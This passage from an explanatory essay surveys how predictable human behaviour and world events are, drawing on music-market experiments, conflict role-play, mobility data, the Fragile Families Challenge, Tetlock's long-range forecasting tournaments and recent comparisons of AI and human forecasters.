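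A simulation can produce realistic answers and still badly misestimate the effect of a treatment. Suppose 40% of people support a policy, and 42% do after reading an argument for it. A simulation that gives 38% and 46% is within four points both times, but it makes the argument look four times as persuasive as it is. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this objection.

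Training on people's past behaviour doesn't necessarily fix this. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested whether predictions from specially trained language models could add anything to real behavioural trials, and found no detectable gain under either of two designs. The paper's proposed explanation is that a model can learn from records of individuals who tends to respond, but those records don't contain the effect of a new treatment. To learn that effect, a model would need descriptions of many past interventions and their results.

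### Listeners who can see each other

In the experiments described so far, each participant chose more or less alone. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, measured what happens when people can see what others chose. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The others were divided among eight "worlds" with the same songs, and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero.

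The researchers could measure how unpredictable a song's success was by averaging the differences in its share of downloads between pairs of the eight worlds. The worlds began identically and the website assigned people to them at random, so a forecaster could not have predicted which songs would do better in which worlds, even with complete information about the songs and the population.

Social influence made success more unequal and less predictable. A second experiment strengthened the influence by listing songs in order of popularity, and both effects grew. Salganik and colleagues reported that the best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but that any other result was possible.

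A simple model (not from the paper) shows how large this effect could get. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. Each song's share eventually settles, and is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. A song's share would differ between two parallel worlds by 33 percentage points on average. If 1,000 listeners in each world chose by coin toss instead, the average difference would be about two points.

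In this model, peeking at the early choices makes the outcome much easier to predict. If 70 of the first 100 listeners choose song A, its final share will probably be between 60% and 78%. Early chance differences persist, unlike errors in a chaotic system, which keep growing. The model overstates this effect because real listeners care about the music and often ignore the crowd. On the other hand, Music Lab's songs didn't change, and their makers couldn't advertise or copy each other as they would in a real market.

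### Acting out a conflict

Conflicts are even harder to predict, because each side reacts to the other. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong compared several ways of forecasting how real conflicts ended. Game theorists, and students using their own judgement, read a description of a conflict and chose the most likely decision from a list. Other students acted out the dispute as the people involved, and their decision served as the forecast.

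In the first five conflicts with interaction between the parties, unaided students were right 27% of the time, the 21 game theorists 28%, and the role-players 61%. Armstrong, writing in Knowledge at Wharton, describes the students' result as no better than chance.

The selection of conflicts might have put the game theorists at a disadvantage. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, therefore added three more, of types that game theorists preferred. The results for all eight were much the same:

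| Method | Forecasts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | 102 | 31% |
| Students using unaided judgement | 357 | 32% |
| Students acting out the conflict | 105 | 62% |

Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, thinks the original design had some biases, but that they favoured the game theorists. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, also tested a method in which forecasters systematically compare the conflict with similar past ones. Forecasts made this way were right 45% of the time. Expertise made no apparent difference to accuracy.

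Role-playing may work because each player only has to respond to what the other side has just done, so nobody has to reason through the whole chain of "they will expect us to expect them to give in". This is the same kind of free-running simulation that Centaur did badly at, but with human players instead of a model. The 105 forecasts cover only eight conflicts, and groups forecasting the same conflict may succeed or fail together, so the evidence is much weaker than forecasts about 105 different conflicts would be.

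The students could also stop when the session ended, no jobs or lives depended on their decisions, and they worked from a description of a dispute that someone else had already reduced to its essentials. Most importantly, the forecasters were given a list of possible decisions. A negotiator in a real dispute has to draw up that list first, and may leave out what the other side is about to do.

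## Individual lives followed over years

Outside the laboratory, people have far more options than two or three keys, but most people spend the night at home and the working day in one other place. Forecasters can predict well from this routine alone, at least over short periods. They are much worse at predicting events that change a life, such as losing a job or a home.

### Where someone will be in an hour

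Song, Qu and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, studied three months of billing records from 50,000 mobile phone users. Each time someone used their phone, the records showed the nearest tower, which covers about 3 km². A typical user's records were blank for about 70% of hours, so the researchers dropped the 5,000 users with the most gaps and estimated what complete records would have shown for the rest. They concluded that a typical user's location in the next hour is 93% predictable.

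The 93% figure is a theoretical ceiling on the accuracy of forecasts, not the result of any actual forecasts. It comes from a two-step calculation. The first step estimates the entropy of a person's movements, which is the average amount of new information, in bits, in each hourly update. Someone who moved at random among 64 places would supply six bits an hour, because it takes six yes-or-no questions to single out one place in 64. The typical user supplied only 0.8 bits, which is as uncertain as a random choice among 1.74 places (2^0.8). The estimate accounts for both how often people visit each place and the order in which they visit them.

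The second step uses a result called Fano's inequality to turn entropy into a limit on accuracy. If a person has entropy *S* and moves among *N* places, the ceiling Π is the solution of

*S* = −Π log₂Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*N* − 1)

The first two terms are the uncertainty about whether the forecast is right. The last term is the uncertainty about where the person is when the forecast is wrong, assuming all other places are equally likely. With *S* = 0.8 and *N* = 64, Π is about 93%.

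The ceiling on predictability was much the same for people who regularly covered hundreds of kilometres as for people who stayed within about ten, and it didn't differ by age or gender. Much of that predictability comes from the order in which people visit places. When the researchers used only how often each person went to each place, the ceiling varied widely between people and was most commonly around 30%.

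Song and colleagues also tried an actual rule, guessing that each user would be wherever they were most often found at that hour of the week. This was right about 70% of the time on average and 90% at night, and it did worst around lunchtime and between six and seven in the evening. The 70% is probably a little too high, because they picked each user's usual place from the same records they used to score the guesses. With three months of records and 70% of the hours blank, there are only about four sightings for each hour of the week, so someone seen in four different places at that hour would still count as correctly predicted once.

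### Most of it is staying put

People don't move much in an hour. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (Ikanovic and Mollgaard, 2016) repeated the calculation with location data from the phones of 604 participants in a Danish study, mostly students. At roughly the same scale as the phone towers, the ceiling on accuracy was 95.5%, but a forecast of "the same place as now" was right 88.3% of the time. Even the best possible forecast could therefore eliminate only about 60% of the errors made by that simple forecast.

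Ikanovic and Mollgaard argue that the original question combines how long someone will stay with where they will go next. To isolate the second, they listed the places each person visited in order, ignoring the time spent at each. The upper limit on predictability fell to 71%. Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016), in *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, made the same comparison with 454 participants from the same Danish study and got similar results.

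| What the forecaster has to name | Estimated ceiling | Accuracy of a simple rule | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 3 km² tower area in the next hour | 93% | 70% (usual place at that hour) | Song and colleagues |
| The 1.7 km square in the next hour | 95.5% | 88% (no change) | Ikanovic and Mollgaard |
| The 50 m square in the next 15 minutes | about 95% | about 70% (no change) | Cuttone and colleagues |
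| The next place visited | 71% | 40% (most common next stop) | Ikanovic and Mollgaard |
| The next place visited | 68% | about 40% (most common next stop) | Cuttone and colleagues |

A researcher can get almost any figure for predictability by choosing the scale. Ikanovic and Mollgaard suggest that predictability approaches 100% as the time step approaches zero or the places grow without limit, because the person will then almost certainly be in the same place at the next step. The upper limit on predictability drops quickly with longer steps or smaller places. Smith and colleagues published estimates in 2014 that put it at 93–95% for squares of 350 metres and steps of five minutes, and at 74–78% for steps of an hour. A longer step is also a longer horizon, so this is one of the few direct measurements of how predictability falls with time, although it covers less than an hour.

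A person's next stop is hard to predict in large part because people often go to new places. Cuttone and colleagues found that 20–25% of moves were to somewhere the person had never been during the study. A method that predicts only previously visited places can therefore be right at most 75–80% of the time. Over a year, participants visited about 200 places on average, about 70% of them only once. The best attempt to predict when someone was about to visit a new place was 41% accurate.

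### Ceilings that forecasters broke through

Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, explain that if the best method is already close to such a ceiling, there's little point in looking for a better one. But this only works if the ceiling is right. Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2019), in *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility*, trained neural networks on three sets of location data and got accuracies well above the supposed ceiling. A true ceiling can't be exceeded, so they concluded that the estimation method was wrong. One reason they give is that where people go depends on where they were a long time before, and the usual estimates miss much of this. They also list an earlier study in which accuracy reached 91% against a ceiling of 88%.

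*A refined maximum predictability for next location prediction with fusion knowledge* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how the estimate can be wrong. A postal worker delivers to a new address each time and returns to the depot at a fixed time after every delivery. Every second trip is completely predictable, so the ceiling on predictability must be at least 50%. The standard method uses only the order of places, not the times, and gives 37%. Another common method can set the ceiling too high. For someone who visits five places once each, it gives 100%, because each place was followed by only one other.

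So the true limit could be higher or lower than 93%. The comparison between staying put and moving is more reliable, because the rules in the table are forecasts that anyone can score.

### Where someone will be next year

*Training Machine Learning Models on Human Spatio-temporal Mobility Data (2025)* reports that researchers have mostly predicted the next stop and done little on movements over days and weeks, partly because long, detailed records are scarce. *Far Out* (Sadilek and Krumm, 2012) is an early exception. It opens with the question of where the reader will be at 2 p.m. 285 days from now. Sadilek and Krumm had GPS records from 307 people and 396 vehicles. For each one, they trained a model on the first half of the record and tested it on the second.

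The model describes any day as a mixture of a few typical days, such as a working Tuesday or a holiday at home. Ten of these patterns were enough to reconstruct nearly everyone's whole record with more than 90% accuracy. To make a forecast, the model calculates which mixture fits the date. It divides the map into triangles with 400-metre sides and predicts either one of the person's ten most visited triangles or "somewhere else". For people who carried GPS loggers, its predictions were right 84% of the time. Wednesdays were the easiest days to predict and weekends the hardest.

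Sadilek and Krumm report that accuracy hardly depended on how far ahead they predicted. This is plausible because the forecast uses the person's weekly routine, not their current location. Where someone spends their other Wednesdays is a much better guide to where they will be on a Wednesday in ten months than where they are this afternoon. Such behaviour, like a bedtime that habit keeps returning to eleven, is about as predictable a year ahead as a week ahead.

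But the evidence for the long horizon is limited. The average record was 46 days long, so the test half ended about three weeks after the training half. The plot of error against horizon, which extends to 80 weeks, comes from a single subject with 162 weeks of data. A prediction of "somewhere else" presumably counted as correct wherever the person had gone, which makes holidays easier to predict.

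Forecasts based on a routine also work only while the routine lasts. Cuttone and colleagues show the calendar of one student who moved home in week 20. A forecast based on the first 19 weeks would have wrongly placed the student at the old home every night after the move. Sadilek and Krumm cut their errors by about 27% by giving recent days more weight, but this helps only after the routine has begun to change. To predict a year ahead, a forecaster also has to know whether the person will move.

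### 160 teams and six outcomes

Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts, two of the three researchers behind Music Lab, took part in the best-known test of predictions about individual lives. It used data from a study that has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also spoke to teachers, tested the children and visited their homes.

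In 2017 the age-15 data existed but outsiders hadn't seen them. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, describe how they used this gap to run a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge. Teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They had to predict six things at age 15:

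- the child's school grades;
- the child's grit (roughly, perseverance);
- whether the family had been evicted;
- how much material hardship it suffered;
- whether the main caregiver had been laid off;
- whether the main caregiver had taken part in job training.

Teams could use the answers for half of the families to build their models, and the organisers kept the rest for scoring. Having those answers made the task easier than real forecasting, since a forecaster in 2009 with data only up to age nine would have had no answers from 2015 to learn from.

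The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports that the best holdout R² was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades. For the other four outcomes, the best scores were between 0.03 and 0.06. In the original units, the winning model's typical error on grades was about 10% smaller than that from predicting the average grade for every child. For the four hardest outcomes, the improvement was 3% or less. These scores are very slightly inflated because the organisers used the same families to pick the best of the 160 entries and to calculate its reported score.

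The organisers compared the entries with a simple regression on four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth. The fourth was the same outcome measured at age nine, or a close substitute, such as earlier school performance when predicting grades. The best entries were only somewhat better than this benchmark, and many were worse. The thousands of extra variables would therefore add very little accuracy to a model used to decide which families get help.

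The teams tried many different methods and ended up with much the same predictions, which makes it less likely that they simply missed a better one. For every outcome, the two most dissimilar entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Averaging the entries didn't help much because they shared most of their errors.

Salganik and colleagues also found that the size of an error depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on the method. This pattern can arise even if no family is harder to predict than another. Suppose one team gives every family a 4% chance of eviction and another gives every family 6%. For a family that was evicted, their squared errors are 0.92 and 0.88. For one that wasn't, they are 0.002 and 0.004. The error depends far more on whether the family was evicted than on which team made the forecast, even though neither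 team distinguished between families. The real results look similar. Every team did badly on the families that were evicted and on the children with unusually high or low grades, because almost all the forecasts stayed close to the average.

The result was awkward for social scientists, who had published more than 750 articles using these data. Salganik and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Perhaps researchers understand children's lives less well than they thought. Perhaps understanding is different from prediction, since researchers can accurately describe a gap between two groups without being able to predict how any member of either will do. Or perhaps existing theories are correct but incomplete, and researchers still need a theory of why lives are hard to predict. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's school of public affairs,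 that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or the theories leave out important variables.

### Asking the families

To find out which it was, Lundberg and colleagues went back to 40 of the families and interviewed 73 people about their lives. They focused on grades and chose many children who had done much better or much worse than the winning model predicted. The person leading each interview didn't know the child's grades or the prediction.

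| Child | Predicted grade average | Actual | What the family described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bella | 3.06 | 1.50 | Her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He did his online schooling in the basement, where he played video games |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought, sometimes physically |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour, grandparents and an aunt kept her life stable |

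Bella's father died after the age-nine survey, the last data the teams could use. Lola's helpers were already around by then, but the survey didn't cover them properly. Hennessey said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest answer available. The model couldn't use that question to distinguish her from other children who gave the same answer.

Charles's grades recovered after his mother ended the basement arrangement, so a forecast of his average over all of secondary school might have been quite accurate. The Challenge happened to use grades from his worst period. Some of what makes a life look unpredictable may be ordinary variation from one term to the next.

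The interviews didn't reveal a small set of missing questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts. Lundberg and colleagues think this is perhaps unsurprising, because specialists from several fields had already helped to choose the study's thousands of variables. The factors that mattered differed in nearly every family. One boy had a wealthy mentor from another state, and another had a landlord who built him a gym in the basement. A survey would need thousands of extra questions to cover such factors, and each would matter to only a few children.

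Adding them would also make the model harder to fit. Even if an expert could cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and guarantee that they interact only in pairs, the teams would have to estimate 500,500 quantities from the grades of 2,121 children.

These stories are perhaps too persuasive. A bad year is easy to explain afterwards, and other children in the study presumably lost a parent and kept their grades up. Lundberg and colleagues say only that the events *may* have caused the outcomes. Because they picked so many of the model's worst misses, we also can't tell from the interviews how much of the overall error comes from later events and how much from poor questions. Better surveys could reduce only the error from poor questions.

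### Would more information help?

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling these outcomes unpredictable. The Challenge shows that they are hard to predict from these variables with current methods. Nobody can tell how much of the remaining error is real randomness and how much is ignorance, because measuring the randomness would require first removing all the ignorance. Yan and Rahal worry that the word "unpredictable" will lead people to give up on forecasts that could one day prevent harm.

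This disagreement is partly about wording. Lundberg and colleagues define their error as irreducible only for a given set of information, and Salganik and colleagues say that their results cover one setting. But the objection is fair against anyone who cites the Challenge as proof that lives can't be predicted. It applies equally to Yan and Rahal's suggestion that life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future", since nobody has evidence for that either.

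Bella's case suggests that better information about risks improves forecasts a lot only when it moves some of the probabilities close to 0 or 1. If excellent medical records had shown, when she was nine, that her father had a 5% chance of dying in the next six years, and if his death would lower her grades by 1.5 points, the best forecast would have fallen by 0.05 × 1.5, or less than a tenth of a point. It would still have been about 3.

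Government and company records cover far more people than any survey. Yan and Rahal say that such data, along with sources like children's autobiographical essays, are beginning to allow high accuracy, though high accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. They cite, among other work, life2vec, a model by Savcisens and colleagues that treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text. Lundberg and colleagues are more doubtful. They say that administrative records reduce learning error because they contain many more cases, but may be less useful for each person than a survey designed for research. For example, a tax file would show the aunt's family business but would not mention the neighbour who got Lola ready for school.

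Both sides agree that the horizon matters. Yan and Rahal point out that it's easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections later, and whether someone will have a child than when. Lundberg and colleagues are pessimistic about prediction in general, but expect exceptions for horizons as short as a day and for outcomes that depend mostly on their own past values. Daily movements fit both exceptions, which is probably why they look so much more predictable than grades or evictions.

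The Challenge can't show how quickly forecasts of a life get worse the further ahead they are made, because it used a single gap of six years. Researchers could find out with the same families by predicting the outcomes at 15 from the data up to birth, then up to ages one, three, five and nine, and comparing the scores. They would have to use the same questions each time, because later interviews covered much more and a forecast from age nine would otherwise look better partly because it used more information.

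## Forecasting tournaments on governments and world events

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a study of governments that is close to the experiment the Fragile Families Challenge did not do. In 1988 and 1997 he asked people to forecast events in the same countries 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and the last forecasts came due in 2022. These questions were a sideline to his larger project on shorter-range forecasts.

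### Experts and chimpanzees

Tetlock published the larger project in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Most of its forecasts were for one to five years ahead. Luke Muehlhauser, in a 2019 review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives examples of the questions, such as whether the majority party in a stable democracy would lose, keep or strengthen its majority two elections later, and whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years.

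Specialists struggled to predict better than people from other fields. They also struggled to beat forecasts based on how often each outcome usually occurs when they predicted changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Reviewers summarized this as experts predicting no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock and colleagues reject that summary, but it persists. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, still reports that many of the experts did worse than chance and all did worse than simple algorithms.

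An expert who scores worse than chance may still know something. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and an expert gives 80% to the favourite and 10% to each of the others. The favourite turns out to be right 45% of the time. On Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, the expert averages 0.83. The chimp, with a third on each answer, scores 0.67. The expert picks the right answer more often than the chimp does but scores worse because 80% is too confident. Giving the favourite 45% and splitting the rest evenly would have scored 0.65, slightly better than the chimp.

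Accuracy fell as the horizon grew, at a rate that Tetlock and colleagues say depended on the region, the period and the subject. The book had almost no results for horizons beyond five years, so it could not show that forecasting that far ahead is futile. People still often cite the project as proof that expert forecasts decline towards chance after five years, and Tetlock has put it that way too. According to Open Philanthropy, when Muehlhauser compared the scores for one to two years with those for three to five, the gap was smaller than that claim had led him to expect.

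### Up to a year ahead

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions about world events. Most questions concerned outcomes one month to one year ahead. The organisers chose questions for which a sensible probability estimate would be between 10% and 90%.

The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which used thousands of unpaid volunteers. The project combined their forecasts and pushed the result towards 0 or 100%. Each year it also named the best 2% superforecasters and put them in teams together. In the second year, according to Kokotajlo, giving even odds to every answer would have scored about 0.27 on the modern scale, and the best superforecaster scored 0.07. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next,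 so luck was not the main reason for their success. Tetlock has said that the project also did 25 to 30% better than a prediction market of professional analysts with classified information.

Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. An unpublished project report, which Open Philanthropy reproduces in part, shows how accuracy varied with the time left before a question closed. It measures accuracy as roughly the probability that an event that happened was given a higher forecast than one that did not, so 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing and 1 is perfect. At about 375 days, ordinary forecasters were close to 0.5, while superforecasters were well above it and did about as well as they did at 125 days. Both groups were nearly perfect just before a question closed.

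Some of the improvement near the end comes only from waiting, as it did with the businesses that had already lasted five years. One question asked whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Suppose the chance was 50% at the start of the year and the risk was the same every day. A forecaster who knew only this and whether a fatal incident had already happened would have an expected Brier score of 0.25 on 1 January, 0.15 at midyear and 0.03 on 1 December. The score falls because either the incident has already happened and the forecaster knows the answer, or less time remains for it to happen.

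This makes the flat stretch for superforecasters between 375 and 125 days rather surprising. It may mean that their knowledge lasts, or that questions open for more than a year were easier than those that opened later. We can't use the chart to separate the two explanations.

### Bombs and borders 25 years ahead

For the long-range study, Tetlock and colleagues chose to ask about things that change slowly. They thought it absurd to ask who would be president of the United States in 25 years, and too easy to ask whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb. They picked countries where an attentive newspaper reader could imagine a change.

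The 1988 group had 13 forecasters, four of whom had spent much of their careers on nuclear weapons or proliferation. The 1997 group had 34. Of these, 11 had written about proliferation and nine about secession, civil war or border disputes, and someone could count as a specialist in both. There were two kinds of question:

- In both years, would each of 21 countries or groups officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one test explosion?
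- In 1997 only, would the borders change in each of 40 cases, through a secession or a shift between neighbours?

The forecasters gave a probability for each horizon. The table compares their Brier scores with the score from always forecasting the events' actual frequency over that horizon.

| Question and horizon | Share that happened | Baseline | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
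| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Always forecasting "no change" scored the same as this baseline or slightly worse.

Nuclear specialists scored an average of 0.034 over the three horizons, and everyone else scored 0.057. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and everyone else 0.092. That difference is well within chance, so specialist knowledge gave no detectable advantage in predicting border disputes.

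Dividing each score by its baseline shows roughly how fast skill declined. Nuclear specialists' error was about two thirds below the baseline at ten years and about half below it at 25. On borders, both groups' error was about a third below the baseline at five and ten years, but only about an eighth below it at 25. These fractions are rough because the published scores have only two decimal places. Forecasts 25 years ahead therefore still showed considerable skill on nuclear weapons, but little on borders.

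Tetlock and colleagues make a similar comparison with raw scores. Error grew by 0.005 a year on borders, 2.5 times as fast as the 0.002 a year on nuclear weapons. Since both rates are rounded to one digit, the true ratio could be from about 1.8 to 3.7. The baseline's error increased by the same 0.08 between 5 and 25 years on both subjects, so rising frequencies don't explain the difference.

The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons came almost entirely from resolution, the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Their resolution was twice that of non-specialists, while calibration was excellent in both groups. At 25 years, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test a bomb and 9% to those that did not. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45%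 for non-specialists, so they were not simply raising more alarms.

One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that one could reproduce most such forecasts by asking a few questions: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions could stop it.

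They also suggest that the engineering needed for a bomb is much better understood than the politics behind border changes. A weapons programme takes years and is hard to hide completely, so a specialist in 1997 could already see some of what led to the 2006 test. Border changes can depend on decisions by people who are not yet in power.

Averaging many people's forecasts helped on both subjects, most of all at 25 years. At that horizon, a simple average did slightly better than a more complex one designed to combine different pieces of information. Tetlock and colleagues infer that forecasters disagreed about the distant future mainly because of random error, which averaging reduces, and less because they knew different things.

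### How much weight the long-range study can bear

The study has serious weaknesses, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge most of them. They had never made it a priority, since few people expected to find any skill at 25 years. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They gave probabilities in steps of ten percentage points and were told to enter zero for anything closer to zero than to 10%. Zeros made up 65% of all their answers. This rounding hardly changes the Brier scores, but it makes a 4% risk look the same as a 0.01% risk.

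The sample of events is even smaller than the sample of people. Across the three horizons, the correct answer to a nuclear question was yes ten times. Pakistan's 1998 tests account for five of these, because both groups were asked about Pakistan and the tests counted at several horizons. The main statistical test of the specialists' advantage still treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, so its result (a probability below 0.001 that chance alone would produce so large a gap) overstates the evidence.

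The specialists' advantage would have held up in some alternative histories, but a nuclear war would have reversed it. If Iran had become a nuclear power, the advantage would have grown slightly. It would also have survived a wider arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya got the bomb too. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave nuclear war an average chance of 5% within ten years, and the others gave it 13%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 on the 10- and 25-year questions, against 0.73 for the others.

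Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the scores and extended them to 100 years. In this projection, border forecasts stop beating a constant guess of 50% just after 50 years, while nuclear specialists still beat it by a wide margin after 100. Each curve is fitted to scores at three horizons, and a constant 50% is very easy to beat for events that rarely happen, so the projection is of little use for planning.

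### Small risks over long periods

A rare event has more chances to happen over a longer horizon. If each year carries an independent 1% risk of nuclear war, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common shortcuts that get this wrong. People add the yearly risks and get 100%, or average them and get 1%.

A forecaster who gave a 20% chance for the first five years should have compounded it to 36% for ten years and 67% for 25. On average, the forecasters' answers were eight percentage points away from the compounded figures and ten away from the figures reached by adding. Most people who began at 10% or more did not raise their forecasts enough for the longer periods. Nuclear specialists came closest to the compounded figures.

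The forecasts of nuclear war show the same pattern. The 1997 group also made these forecasts for 50 and 100 years. The "implied" columns below show the result of applying the formula to each group's ten-year figure.

| Horizon | Specialists | Implied | Non-specialists | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | | 13% | |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
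| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' century figure is exactly what their ten-year figure implies, while the non-specialists' is far too low to match theirs. This comparison is a little unfair to the non-specialists because they disagreed with each other more, and averaging a group's compounded forecasts always gives a lower figure than compounding the group's average forecast.

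The same effect matters for a single forecaster who is unsure of the rate. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of a war within a century is only 43%, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero. The chance is 63.4% only if the forecaster is sure of the rate and the rate stays the same.

Past accuracy doesn't show which 100-year forecast to believe. The specialists did better on the first 25 years, but the two groups gave almost the same answer for 100 years. And because we can observe only one history, nobody can tell whether the true yearly risk between 1997 and 2022 was 5% and the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller.

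In 2022 Tetlock helped to run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists estimated the chances of human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100. They also answered shorter-term questions that could be scored by 2025. Neither group was clearly more accurate on these, and participants' accuracy was unrelated to their views of the long-run danger. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Two AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at about 2%, and specialists had put it at about 9%.

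### Why older forecasts are hard to score

Because each result takes 25 years, Muehlhauser looked for past long-range forecasts that someone could score now and commissioned a new study of them. He concluded for Open Philanthropy that it is hard to learn much of value from these records.

Many forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964 someone predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Other forecasts are precise but still difficult to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The commissioned study found two sources to check it against, but neither had a figure for 2000.

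Even a clear and checkable forecast seldom comes with a probability. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% confident in each, but overconfident if they were 90% confident. Forecasts also usually lack a baseline, so a reader can't tell whether the forecaster was perceptive or chose easy questions.

Many of the forecasters had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their answers. The studies seldom compared methods in a way that could show why one forecaster did better than another. Open Philanthropy also doubted that past exercises resembled its own forecasts about grants, which staff write quickly and which often concern events with no base rate to start from.

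Many of these old forecasts are also about aggregates, such as population, fuel efficiency or carbon dioxide, so even a good record on them would be weak evidence of how well anyone can predict a particular government's decisions.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters, but only over short periods. The forecasting website Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. According to Metaculus (2026), the Cup adds new questions every week and its current season runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027, so its forecasts can extend hardly more than four months ahead.

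In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the top two places and an AI system came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives the summer standings on 20 August, when a bot called laertes led with 661 points, two people followed with 621 and 588, and bots held five of the top ten places. When the season ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, and an AI had won for the first time. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close.

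A season has only about fifty questions, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes, so luck plays a large part in who wins. A direct comparison between teams is more informative. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The table gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie.

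| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is too small to distinguish from chance, since a gap at least this large would appear about 93% of the time if the teams were equally good. Human professionals still took the top four places on a combined leaderboard and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Adding more bots made the machine team worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

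The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. It says that language models have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It cites a case in which news was shifting market prices before a US central bank decision, but superforecasters barely changed their forecast and were right. An AI system that relies on market prices would have changed its forecast as they moved.

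Good Judgment also notes that the Metaculus questions are all short-term, which limits the conclusions they can support. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the average gap between prediction and answer was 38 days. Nobody has scored AI forecasters over 5 or 25 years, because they haven't existed for long enough. Giving a current model Tetlock's questions from 1997 would not be a fair substitute, because its training data covers later events such as the nuclear tests of 1998.

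### Why the results do not form one curve

Plotting error against horizon for all these tournaments on one graph would be misleading. The best superforecaster had an error score of 0.07 on questions that mostly looked less than a year ahead, while nuclear specialists scored 0.05 at 25 years, so the graph would suggest that people predict the distant future better than the near one.

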